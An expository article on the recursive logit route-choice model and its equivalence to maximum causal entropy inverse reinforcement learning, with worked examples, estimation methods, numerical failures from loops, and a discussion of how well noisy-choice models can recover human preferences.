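# The recursive logit model as a model of imperfectly rational people in inverse reward learning

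## Inferring what people want from imperfect choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what people want from what they do. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem as finding the reward function (a numerical statement of goals) behind optimal behaviour. Economists were already working on almost the same problem, which they called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the two fields independently arrived at similar mathematics.

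People do not behave optimally, so transport economics and IRL both need a rule for how wants lead to imperfect actions. Transport economists built one such rule, the recursive logit model, to describe how drivers choose routes through a road network. At every junction, the model adds a random term to the value of each road, and the driver takes the road with the highest total. IRL researchers arrived at the same rule in a different way, and much of their field relies on it or on close variants.

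A driver makes the same trip to work every morning. The expressway takes 20 minutes and the river road takes 24, but one morning the driver takes the river road. An observer who wants to learn the driver's preferences has to decide whether the driver likes the river or made a mistake, and the two answers lead to different advice the next day.

Cases like this are the norm. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tracked volunteers' cars by GPS around Minneapolis and St. Paul and found that only about 34% of trips followed the fastest path exactly. For commutes, which are longer and offer more alternatives, the figure was 13.5%. In almost 90% of cases, the chosen route took less than five minutes longer than the fastest one. Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding individual routing behaviour*, followed 526 private cars for 18 months and compared each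 driver's favourite route between two places with the top suggestion of a popular routing service. The two differed in about 53% of cases, though Lima and colleagues stress that the service's suggestion is only its own estimate of the best route. Neither dataset records why drivers chose their routes. Zhu and Levinson mention drivers who drop off a child, stop for a coffee or like some feature of the road, but they also cite evidence that people systematically misjudge travel times. On a GPS trace, a detour the driver wanted and one made by mistake can look alike.

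### States, actions and rewards

Both fields describe such a situation as a Markov decision process. The *demonstrator* is the person whose choices the observer sees, here the driver. A *state* s is the demonstrator's situation at one moment, including everything that affects what can happen next. For the driver, this is the current junction and perhaps the hour. An *action* a is something the demonstrator can do in that state, such as turning onto the river road. The *transition* probability p(s′|s,a) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The *reward* r(s,a), which economists call utility, measures how much the demonstrator values taking action a in state s. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards further in the future. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

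A good action now can lead somewhere bad, so the immediate reward is not enough to rank actions. The *ordinary optimal value* of an action adds to its reward the best that the demonstrator can expect afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s'), \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

Suppose the driver cares only about time, every four minutes on the road reduces the reward by one unit, and γ is 1, which causes no problems for a trip that soon ends. At the junction, the expressway then has a value of −5 and the river road −6.

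Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and looks for a good policy. IRL tries to infer the reward from data that contain states, actions and next states but no rewards. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, calls the problem "inverse" because the rewards are missing. To infer the reward from the actions, the observer has to assume a *behavioural model*, a rule that determines the policy each reward produces.

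### Why perfect choice fails on real data

The simplest behavioural model is perfect choice: in every state the demonstrator takes the action with the highest value. Consider what happens when an observer uses it. In the Bayesian version of IRL, the observer starts with a prior belief about each candidate reward and multiplies it by the probability of every observed action under that reward:

$$P(r \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(r)\prod_t \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t).$$

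Here π_r is the policy that the behavioural model derives from r. Under perfect choice, the river road has probability zero for any reward that favours the expressway. A single morning on the river road therefore makes the product zero and rules out that reward, however many other mornings fit it. If the driver takes the expressway on 249 mornings and the river road on one, the rewards that favour the river road are ruled out too. Only rewards under which the two roads are worth exactly the same remain, so the observer concludes that the driver has no preference between them, even though the driver almost always took the expressway.

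Rawat and Rust call this a problem of statistical degeneracy. Unless actions are exactly tied, the optimal policy picks one action in each state with certainty, but real people in the same observed state do different things. Both fields address this by adding a random term, which gives every available action some probability. An unusual choice is then weak evidence against the model rather than a refutation of it.

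### Random utility and the softmax

The random term came into economics through the study of single choices, such as whether to commute by car or by bus. Daniel McFadden developed the idea in a November 1972 working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, and later described its origins in Access Magazine. He had noticed that people with different tastes will choose differently, each in their own interest, even when they face the same prices and travel times. To turn that variety into probabilities, he drew on the work of the psychologists and economists Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. The result is the theory of *random utility*. Train's standard textbook, *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, states it in general form. The researcher can see some of the factors behind a choice but not others, and together they determine the choice completely. On this view,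 the choice seems random only because some of its causes are hidden from the researcher.

To calculate choice probabilities, a researcher must choose a distribution for the hidden part. The observer models the value of option a as v_a, and a random term, or shock, ε_a represents the hidden part. The demonstrator takes the option with the largest total v_a + ε_a. In the logit model, each ε_a is a *Gumbel shock*, an independent draw from the type I extreme value distribution, for which the probability that ε is at most x is exp(−exp(−x/μ)). The *noise scale* μ sets the size of the shocks, whose standard deviation is about 1.28μ.

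Kang proves in a few lines what follows from this. Hold the total for option a at some number x. The chance that every rival option falls below x is a product of Gumbel probabilities, and because each one is an exponential, the product collapses into a single exponential that depends on the rivals only through a sum of terms exp(v_b/μ). Averaging over all possible x then leaves

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\exp(v_a/\mu)}{\sum_b \exp(v_b/\mu)}.$$

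Economists call this formula the multinomial logit, and machine learning researchers call it the *softmax*. With two options it reduces to the logistic curve, because the difference between two independent Gumbel shocks has a logistic distribution, as Germán Rodríguez notes.

For the driver, the values were −5 for the expressway and −6 for the river road. With μ = 1, the probability of taking the expressway is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, so the driver takes the river road on about 27 mornings in a hundred. The probability of taking the expressway rises to 0.98 with μ = 0.25 and drops to 0.56 with μ = 4. Many papers write the formula with the *rationality coefficient* 1/μ instead of μ, so a higher number means more careful choices.

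IRL uses the formula backwards. If the observer sees how often the driver takes each road, the gap between their values is

$$v_a - v_b = \mu \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}.$$

From the driver's 249 mornings on the expressway and one on the river route, we can now sensibly infer that the expressway is better for the driver by about 5.5 times μ. This inference relies on the model's strong assumption that how often people choose an option shows how strongly they prefer it, which causes many later problems.

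The Gumbel distribution is used because it gives a closed-form formula, not for any deep psychological reason. Most other distributions leave an integral that a computer has to approximate, but Train warns that the restrictions needed for a closed form can make a model unrealistic. The recursive logit model applies the softmax at every junction, with v_a now including both the value of the road just ahead and the expected value of everything beyond it. Softmax models of behaviour are still commonly used in reward learning. For example, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives each action in a demonstration a softmax probability based on its long-run value.

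### Predicting a choice and learning a value

Behavioural models have two different uses, and the first is prediction. A traffic planner who can predict that 27% of drivers will take the river road can time the signals without knowing why they take it.

The other job is to learn what someone values so that a machine can act on it in situations the data never covered. A self-driving car might watch a driver for a year and then have to choose routes in a different city. The driver may slightly prefer fast roads and take a slower one by mistake on 27% of mornings. Or the driver may take the slower road deliberately on those mornings, to drop a child off at a school by the river. Both accounts fit the observed frequencies equally well. The car should always take the fast road if the first is true, but then the child wouldn't get to school if the second is. The softmax model with a single gap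 in value amounts to the first account, so a car that maximises the inferred reward ignores the choices made on the 27% of mornings.

McFadden's best-known forecast shows how different the two jobs can be. Before the Bay Area Rapid Transit railway opened in San Francisco, the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, fitted a logit model and forecast 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. But by McFadden's own account in Access Magazine, the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would keep using the bus. Those errors barely affected the forecast of the railway's overall share. A planner who had used the same estimates to decide how many parking spaces and feeder buses the stations needed would have provided too few.

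That forecast was at least about a new railway. A model's success in reproducing the behaviour it was fitted to is even weaker evidence about preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of route-choice models and IRL, notes that a reward that reproduces today's traffic may still give wrong predictions once a toll is introduced or a road is closed. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) has a plainer example, a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model can predict this person's smoking almost perfectly and still be wrong about what they value.

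The reason to learn a person's reward rather than copy their policy is that a reward should carry over to new circumstances. Ng and Russell called it the most "transferable definition of the task", in a passage quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a machine imitate that person. To do better than the person, the machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. It gets this from the error model, the part of the behavioural model that most work on IRL treats as a technicality. Better prediction won't provide this information, because separating what a person wants from their mistakes doesn't make predictions more accurate. Christiano grants that a simple error model is approximately right in narrow domains, such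 as driving from A to B. This doesn't extend to tasks like designing a city or running a company.

### The argument for the model

The argument for using the recursive logit model to learn values is roughly that people make unsystematic mistakes in pursuing what they want, and the model can separate those mistakes from their wants. Given enough data, the argument goes, the model will determine what people want, and small errors in the model will cause only small errors in the answer. This reasoning depends on five premises.

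1. The noise represents error. A machine that maximises the inferred reward discards the noise, which is fine if the noise consisted of mistakes. Economists mostly read it differently. For Rawat and Rust the shocks are parts of the reward that the demonstrator can see and the observer can't, so the demonstrator is not making mistakes at all.

2. The noise is independent, both across options and across decisions. A driver who wrongly believes that a bridge is closed will avoid every route that crosses it, and will do so again at the next junction and probably the next day. Tran and colleagues point out that independent shocks on each road restrict how the model's drivers can switch between routes, and that habits or private information can break the assumption that the current state holds everything relevant to the next choice.

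3. The noise has no systematic direction. Every option gets its shock from the same distribution, so in the model the best option is always the most frequent one, and an option becomes rarer the worse it is. The regretful smoker picks the worse option every day, which the model can only register as a liking for cigarettes.

4. If the model is right, the data reveal the reward. Ng and Russell already found that a large set of rewards can make the same policy optimal; a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Noisy choices help, since their frequencies say something about the size of the gaps between options. Rawat and Rust nevertheless count the problem of many rewards behind one pattern of behaviour among the basic difficulties that both fields still face.

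5. Small departures from the model do small harm. Nobody thinks that people literally draw Gumbel shocks, so some *misspecification*, a difference between the assumed behavioural model and the way the demonstrator really chooses, is certain. Steinhardt and Evans give a reason to worry about it. Someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person simply enjoys boring work predicts 99 days out of 100 correctly. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal, it may miss two or three days and lose the comparison. A method that selects for predictive accuracy would then settle on the love of boring work, and a machine acting on that reward would find the person more of it.

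## How the recursive logit model generates choices

The softmax formula requires a list of options because its denominator has a term for each one. A trip across a real city has too many possible routes to list, and infinitely many if a driver may circle a block. For a long time, researchers dealt with this by generating a few plausible routes for each trip and treating those as the only options.

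*A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) shows how omitting routes from a logit model can distort its estimates. The tutorial simulated trips through a small network with 15 routes, using a true travel-time coefficient of −2, so each unit of time lowered the reward by 2. It then fitted a logit model that listed only five of the routes, plus the route each driver had taken if it was missing. The fit never converged properly and left a coefficient of +3.35, as if the drivers enjoyed long trips. Each unlisted route was an option only for the drivers who took it, so in the data it was chosen every time it was available, however slow it was. With all 15 routes on the list, the estimate was −2.15, with a standard error of 0.16.

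*A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013) has the driver choose one road at a time, so the researcher doesn't have to generate a list of routes. Its recursive logit model also gives −2.15 on the simulated trips.

The model combines McFadden's logit with an idea from John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month, Zurcher could replace a bus's engine or keep it running. In Rust's model, the value of keeping an engine included what Zurcher could expect from all later months. A precedent in transport research was Robert Dial's 1971 method, which spreads traffic over a network without listing routes. In IRL, Ziebart and colleagues had already published an equivalent model in 2008, derived from the principle of maximum entropy.

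### One junction at a time

In the recursive logit model, a state s is the road link the driver is on, and the actions are the links that leave the junction at the end of s. Choosing link a takes the driver onto a with certainty, so the action is also the next state. Some researchers use junctions as states instead, which is simpler, but with links as states the reward r(s,a) can depend on both the old road and the new one, so the model can include a penalty for left turns or U-turns. The destination d is an *absorbing state*, an artificial link that ends the trip and brings no further reward. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

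When the driver reaches a junction, every outgoing link gets a fresh Gumbel shock ε_a, independent of all the others, including any from an earlier visit to the same junction. The driver sees these shocks but not the ones at junctions further on, and for those has to rely on an average. The value of being in state s is therefore

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a \in A(s)} \{\, r(s,a) + V(a) + \varepsilon_a \,\}\Big], \qquad V(d) = 0,$$

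where A(s) is the set of links the driver can take next. This is a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of each position through the values of the positions that can follow it. V(s) is the *soft value*. Unlike the ordinary optimal value V*, it takes account of the fact that the driver will choose again at the next junction, after seeing the shocks there.

Gumbel shocks give this expectation a simple form. Write q_a for r(s,a) + V(a). As in the derivation of the softmax, the chance that the best total q_a + ε_a falls below a number x is a product of Gumbel probabilities, which collapses into a single one:

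$$\prod_a \exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-q_a)/\mu}\right) = \exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-L)/\mu}\right), \qquad L = \mu \ln \sum_a e^{q_a/\mu}.$$

The right-hand side is another Gumbel distribution, shifted by L. The best of several options thus behaves like a single option worth L, and the soft value is this *log-sum*:

$$V(s) = \mu \ln \sum_{a \in A(s)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a)+V(a)}{\mu}\right).$$

This step requires shocks that average zero. The basic Gumbel distribution has a mean of about 0.58μ, so Mai, Frejinger and Fosgerau (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, subtract that amount. The subtraction does not affect the probabilities in a single choice, but it does in a sequence of choices. Without it, every junction would add 0.58μ to the value of a trip, and the model's drivers would favour routes with many junctions.

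The probability of taking link a is the softmax of the totals. Dividing by the sum is the same as subtracting V(s) in the exponent, so

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s,a) + V(a) - V(s)}{\mu}\right).$$

### A network with three routes

In a small example with μ = 1, a driver starts at the origin of a road network. Link A leads straight to the destination and has a reward of −3. Link B has a reward of −1 and leads to a junction, where the driver can finish the trip on link C (reward −1) or link D (reward −2).

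The calculation starts near the destination and works backwards. The middle junction has a value of ln(e⁻¹ + e⁻²) = −0.687. This is higher than −1, the reward of the better link, because the shocks will sometimes make D the better choice. At the origin, B is worth −1 − 0.687 = −1.687 and A is worth −3. The origin's value is ln(e⁻³ + e⁻¹·⁶⁸⁷) = −1.449, and the probability of B is exp(−1.687 + 1.449) = 0.788. A driver who ignored the later shocks would value B at −2 and take it with probability 0.731.

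At the middle junction, the driver picks C with probability 0.731 and D with probability 0.269. Multiplying the link probabilities gives the routes:

| Route | Total reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | 0.212 |
| B, then C | −2 | 0.576 |
| B, then D | −3 | 0.212 |

### From links to whole routes

The two routes with a total reward of −3 are equally likely, although one involves a single choice and the other two. This is true in general. As link probabilities multiply, their exponents add up. The value of each junction along the way appears once with a plus sign, as the value of what lies ahead, and once with a minus sign, when the driver arrives there. These terms cancel. For a route σ through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T = d with total reward R(σ),

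$$P(\sigma) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s_t,s_{t+1}) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)}{\mu}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{R(\sigma) - V(s_0)}{\mu}\right).$$

V(s₀) is the same for every route from the origin, so a route's probability is proportional to exp(R(σ)/μ). The model is therefore equivalent to McFadden's logit with complete routes as the options. Fosgerau and colleagues show that this equivalence holds even when loops make the number of routes infinite.

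As a result, no amount of trip data can show how a driver decides. Suppose one driver chooses a road at each junction as described above, while another compares all complete routes before leaving, with one independent Gumbel shock for each route, and then follows the one chosen. Both drivers have the same probability of taking any given route.

The intermediate values cancel only when every link has the same μ, because otherwise they enter with different weights. A discount factor γ below 1 also prevents the cancellation, since a junction's value then counts as γV in the choice that leads to it and as V in the choice made there.

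### Solving for the values

In the small network it was possible to start at the destination and work backwards. Real road networks have loops, so the value of each junction depends on the others and there is no last junction to start from. Here too the common μ helps. Let z(s) = exp(V(s)/μ). Exponentiating the log-sum gives

$$z(s) = \sum_{a \in A(s)} e^{r(s,a)/\mu}\, z(a), \qquad z(d) = 1.$$

These are linear equations. In the example, the middle junction has z = 0.368 + 0.135 = 0.503 and the origin has z = 0.050 + 0.368 × 0.503 = 0.235, whose logarithm is the −1.449 found earlier. For a whole city, the researcher collects the weights exp(r(s,a)/μ) in a matrix M and solves z = Mz + b, where b is 1 at the destination and 0 elsewhere. The solution z(s) equals the sum of exp(R(σ)/μ) over every route from s to the destination, so the researcher can sum over infinitely many routes without listing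 them.

Linear equations save a lot of estimation time. One application in Zimmermann and Frejinger's table is a study of cyclists in Eugene, Oregon, on a network of 42,384 links. The recursive logit model took an hour to estimate, while a nested version, in which μ varies between links and the equations are no longer linear, took 336 hours. Even so, *Estimating the perturbed utility route choice model with trip-level data* (2026) describes recursive logit as challenging to apply to large networks because it requires inverting large matrices.

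### Estimating the rewards

So far the rewards were known. To infer them, the researcher writes the reward of a link as a weighted sum of things that can be measured:

$$r(s,a) = \beta_1\,\text{time}(a) + \beta_2\,\text{left turn}(s,a) + \beta_3\,\text{U-turn}(s,a) + \beta_4.$$

The constant β₄ is a fixed cost for every link. *Maximum likelihood* estimation then looks for the weights β that give the observed trips the highest probability. Thanks to the cancellation, the logarithm of that probability for N trips is short:

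$$\ell(\beta) = \frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left[R_\beta(\sigma_n) - V_\beta(s_0^n)\right].$$

The log-likelihood compares the reward of the route each driver took with the soft value of all the routes the driver could have taken. Weights that raise the rewards of the chosen routes don't increase the likelihood if they raise the rewards of all the other routes equally.

Suppose a researcher knows that the reward in the three-route network is β times length, with lengths of 3, 1, 1 and 2 for A, B, C and D, but doesn't know β. With μ set to 1, the likelihood is highest at β = −1.02 if 58 out of 100 drivers take the short route BC, and at β = −2.08 if 80 do. The drivers in the second case may dislike distance about twice as much as those in the first, or they may dislike it equally and have shocks about half as large. The choices depend only on β/μ, so researchers usually set μ to 1.

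The standard way to maximize the likelihood is Rust's *nested fixed-point algorithm*. An outer loop sets the weights, and an inner loop solves for the corresponding values, separately for each destination. The outer loop then uses the resulting likelihood to update the weights, and the two steps repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

Fosgerau and colleagues first applied the model to a network with more than 3,000 nodes and 7,000 links. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (Tran, Mai and Ha, 2025) describes the data, which come from the Swedish town of Borlänge and have since become a standard test. They contain 1,832 trips to 466 destinations, with more than 37,000 link choices. In the paper's best fit, the coefficients are −2.49 for each unit of travel time, −0.93 for a left turn, −4.46 for a U-turn and −0.41 for each link. Drivers would therefore accept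 about 1.8 extra units of travel time to avoid a U-turn. This ratio doesn't depend on μ, which makes it easier to interpret than the coefficients.

### Loops and infinite values

Mai and colleagues note that routes with loops have a very small probability in the Borlänge data, but in the model that probability is never zero. If we add a link with a reward of −1 from the middle junction of the three-route network back to the origin, a full lap has a total reward of −2, so each lap multiplies a route's weight by e⁻² ≈ 0.135. In the model, 13.5% of trips then include at least one pointless lap, and 1.8% include two or more.

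Those weights form the series 1 + 0.135 + 0.135² + …, which has a finite sum. If the negative rewards for laps are small enough compared with μ, the sum is infinite and the model breaks down. Tran, Mai and Ha construct a small network where this can happen. The driver can go from the origin to either of two neighbouring junctions, each of which leads both to the destination and back to the origin. Say that μ is 1 and every link between the origin and its neighbours has a reward of −0.3. A lap through one neighbour has a weight of e⁻⁰·⁶ = 0.549, but there are two possible laps, so the total is 1.098. Since this is more than 1, each further lap adds more to the sum than the one before, even though every link has a negative reward. The driver gains more from the fresh shocks at each junction than they lose by driving, and would do best to keep circling. Solving the linear equations anyway gives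 a negative z, which has no logarithm.

Oyama (2022) explains in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models* that, in general, the values are finite if the spectral radius of M, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, is below 1. A sufficient but not necessary condition is that the weights exp(r(s,a)/μ) of the links leaving each junction add up to less than 1. Where three links leave a junction, this holds if each has a reward below −1.1μ. Larger shocks can therefore make the values infinite, just as rewards closer to zero can. On any network where two loops share a junction, a large enough μ makes the values infinite, so the undiscounted model cannot describe very erratic drivers there.

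The problem is worst during estimation. The outer loop tries many sets of weights, and if one set yields no finite values, the search can fail, even if the starting and true weights both yield finite values. Researchers often try to prevent this by including only features that lower utility and adding a large fixed penalty for U-turns. Oyama points out that neither precaution guarantees a solution.

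### Cyclists in Amsterdam

Koch and Dugundji (2020) ran into most of these difficulties in *A review of methods to model route choice behavior of bicyclists*. They wanted to know whether cyclists care about water, greenery, traffic noise and cycle paths, among other things, as well as distance. They used 29,684 bicycle trips in and around Amsterdam, which volunteers recorded with a phone app during one week in September 2016.

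Their first model used junctions as states and had about 46,000 links, and the solver returned incorrect results for it. Their own software agreed with published code on published examples, so a programming error was unlikely. Neither restricting the map to the city centre nor removing the footpaths helped. When they switched to links as states, the equations for the whole city had a valid solution, but for some trips the computed z at the origin was exactly zero. They could estimate the model only for the city centre and for trips of at most 30 links, which left 987 trips.

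A z of exactly zero is a rounding error. Standard computer arithmetic rounds any positive number smaller than about e⁻⁷⁴⁵ to zero, and z can get that small on a long trip with high costs. Software can avoid this by working with V directly instead of its exponential. But an infinite value comes from the model itself, so better arithmetic can't fix it.

Koch and Dugundji then tried a model with travel time alone, for trips of up to 40 links, and calculated the likelihood for coefficients between −1 and −25. They got valid results only between about −18.02 and −21.01. Weaker coefficients gave a likelihood with an impossible sign, presumably because they penalized laps too little, and stronger ones produced zeros. When they allowed longer trips, no coefficient worked.

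This casts doubt on some of their estimates. In the model with travel time alone, the estimated coefficient was −18.04, at the edge of the range where the calculation works, with a standard error of only 0.007. In a model that also included junctions and turns, it was −2.91. The first estimate probably reflects the limits of the solver more than anything about cyclists, and its standard error does not measure that problem.

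In another test, on an artificial grid of 625 junctions, Koch and Dugundji gave a single link a positive reward, and the solver could no longer find a valid solution. In theory, a link can have a positive reward as long as every loop through it has a sufficiently negative total reward, and Oyama cites studies that successfully included positive attributes. But cyclists do enjoy parts of their trips. Koch and Dugundji mention bridges, which a researcher might give a negative reward because of the slope, although some people would go out of their way for the view. They also mention parks, which people may take a detour to ride through during the day but avoid at night. This limitation is awkward for anyone who wants to learn what people value, because the model is easiest to estimate if the researcher assumes in advance that people like nothing along the way.

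### Repairs and newer estimation methods

Oyama's solution is to limit the number of links in a trip. The state then includes how many choices the driver has already made, and the driver can only enter a link if the destination can still be reached within the limit. The values can be calculated backwards from the last permitted step, as in the three-route network, so they are always finite. Using this version, Oyama found that pedestrians prefer streets with greenery, in an application where the original model had numerical problems. The limit also improved fit and prediction by excluding long detours and repeated loops, but the researcher has to choose it. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (Tran, Mai and Hoang, 2025) extends the state in a similar way to exclude routes that miss a deadline or need more energy than the vehicle has.

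Tran, Mai and Ha keep the original model but change how to estimate it. They drop the inner loop and solve for the values V and β together, requiring only that each V(s) is at least as large as its log-sum. A lower value at the origin raises the likelihood, so maximising the likelihood lowers the values until they equal their log-sums, provided that the driver can reach every state from the origin. Replacing "equal to" with "at least" makes the problem *convex*, so a search cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not the best overall.

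They compared this convex method with the nested algorithm on 20 artificial networks with loops, running each method 40 times per network. The nested algorithm succeeded in 2.5% to 85% of runs, depending on the network. The convex method succeeded in every run on 15 of the networks. Its lowest success rate was 47.5%, on a network with 50 nodes where the nested algorithm succeeded in 85% of runs.

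The full Borlänge network was too big for the convex method, so Tran, Mai and Ha removed about 90% of the links for each origin-destination pair, keeping the ones that drivers were most likely to use. They estimated the weights on these smaller networks and used them as the starting point for the nested algorithm on the full network. This produced the fit described earlier, in which avoiding a U-turn is worth 1.8 units of travel time. The nested algorithm failed when they started it with every weight at −1.5.

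They also tried using the nested algorithm for both stages. On the smaller networks it returned a positive log-likelihood, which would require probabilities greater than 1. Starting from those weights, it reached an answer on the full network, but the fit was clearly worse, and avoiding a U-turn was worth only 1.0 units of travel time. A convex problem has a single best fit, so this run must have stopped before reaching it. The coefficients alone didn't reveal the problem, since all of them were negative and of a plausible size.

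## Maximum causal entropy and why it gives the same model

IRL researchers derived the recursive logit's choice probabilities without assuming any shocks. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) considered an observer who knows only what a demonstrator does on average. They proposed that the observer should attribute to the demonstrator the most random policy that fits those averages, counting only randomness in the demonstrator's actions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting method the most popular form of IRL.

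### Matching averages

The observer averages *features*, which are measurable quantities f(s,a) such as the length of a road or whether it involves a left turn. The observer adds up each feature over a trip, then averages the totals over all trips. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, any policy with the same expected totals as the demonstrator's earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. A machine could therefore do as well as the demonstrator without learning the weights.

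However, many policies have the same totals. In the three-route network, routes A and BD have length 3 and route BC has length 2. If 58 out of 100 drivers take BC, the average length is 2.42 no matter how the other 42 split between A and BD.

Ziebart and his co-authors chose among these possibilities by taking the distribution with the highest entropy, a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy is the average of −ln p over the possible outcomes. It is zero if one outcome is certain and highest if all are equally likely. Sending all 42 remaining drivers down A gives an entropy of 0.68, while splitting them evenly between A and BD gives 0.97, the highest value that an average length of 2.42 allows. The resulting shares of 58%, 21% and 21% are softmax probabilities with a weight of ln(21/58) = −1.02 per unit of length, which is also the maximum likelihood estimate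 that the recursive logit gave for 58 drivers on the short route.

### How constraints become rewards

In a sequential problem, the *causal entropy* of a policy adds up the randomness of each action, given the state in which the demonstrator takes it:

$$H_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Write F for the feature totals of a trip and F̄ for their average in the data. The problem is then

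$$\max_\pi\; \mu H_c(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[F] = \bar F.$$

The factor μ has no effect on which policy wins, but it will set the scale of the rewards. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to give each feature a *Lagrange multiplier*, a price β_k for every unit by which the policy's total exceeds the observed one. The observer then maximizes

$$\mu H_c(\pi) + \beta \cdot \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[F] - \bar F\big).$$

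For fixed Lagrange multipliers β, the term in F̄ is constant and doesn't affect which policy is best. The best policy therefore maximizes the expected sum of β·f(s,a) over the trip, plus μ times the causal entropy. The multipliers act as reward weights, with r(s,a) = β·f(s,a). This reward comes from requiring the policy to match the observed averages, so the derivation doesn't have to assume that the demonstrator was maximizing anything.

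The best policy follows by working backwards from the end of the trip. In state s, let q_a be the reward of action a plus the expected value of the next state. The observer has to choose probabilities π_a that maximize

$$\sum_a \pi_a\,(q_a - \mu \ln \pi_a).$$

Increasing π_a changes this sum at the rate q_a − μ ln π_a − μ. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every action, because otherwise moving probability from one action to another would raise the sum. So q_a − μ ln π_a equals a constant c for all actions, which gives π_a = exp((q_a − c)/μ). Because the probabilities add up to 1, this is the softmax, and c is the log-sum of the values q_a. Every term in the bracket equals c, so the maximum is also c. The value of the state is therefore the log-sum, as in the recursive logit.

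It remains to find the prices. For softmax choices, the average log-likelihood of the observed trips is (β·F̄ − V_β(s₀))/μ, provided that chance events in the data occur as often as the transition probabilities imply. If the weight on feature k rises slightly, the value V_β(s₀) rises by the amount of feature k that the model's demonstrator expects to collect. The policy changes too, but it was already the best one for the old weights, so a small change in it has no first-order effect on the value. The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore

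$$\nabla_\beta\, \ell = \frac{1}{\mu}\big(\bar F - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[F]\big),$$

the observed features minus the expected ones.

Suppose the observer starts with a weight of −0.5 on length and μ = 1. The model then puts 45% of drivers on the short route, for an average length of 2.55. Real drivers average 2.42, so the slope is −0.13 and the observer makes the weight more negative. At −1.02 the two averages agree, so the slope is zero and the constraint holds. Maximizing entropy under the constraint is thus the same calculation as maximizing the softmax likelihood. Each step requires solving for the soft values again, which is also why the nested fixed-point algorithm is computationally demanding.

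The method works only if a policy with some randomness in every state can match the observed averages. If all 100 drivers took the short route, the average length would be exactly 2, and the weight would keep falling towards minus infinity instead of settling on a value. The usual remedy, which Ziebart and colleagues mention, is to require only an approximate match.

### When chance also has a say

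The first version of the method, published two years earlier in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), maximized the entropy of whole trajectories rather than of actions. On a road network this makes no difference, because a driver who turns onto a road always ends up on it. Gleave and Toyer show that a trajectory's entropy is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the transitions. If chance also affects what happens next, a policy can increase the transition entropy by choosing actions with unpredictable outcomes, so maximizing the total favours those actions.

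The 2008 paper handled chance with an approximation that has a similar bias. It weighted each trajectory by exp(R/μ) times the probability of the chance events along the way, on the assumption that random transitions have only a limited effect on behaviour. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls this a heuristic argument. The two versions value an action differently:

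$$\text{2008:}\;\; r(s,a) + \mu \ln \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,e^{V(s')/\mu} \qquad\quad \text{2010:}\;\; r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

Suppose a driver can take a safe road with a reward of −3 or head for a bridge that is open half the time. The reward is −1 if the bridge is open and −9 if it is closed, because the driver must then take a long detour. The driver finds out only on arrival. The bridge is worth −5 on average, 2 less than the safe road, so with μ = 1 the causal version predicts that 12% of drivers head for the bridge. The 2008 formula gives the bridge a value of ln(0.5e⁻¹ + 0.5e⁻⁹) = −1.69 and predicts that 79% do. Making the detour ten times worse would barely change this prediction, because the bridge is open half the time and the formula therefore never puts its value more than ln 2 = 0.69 below the reward for finding it open.

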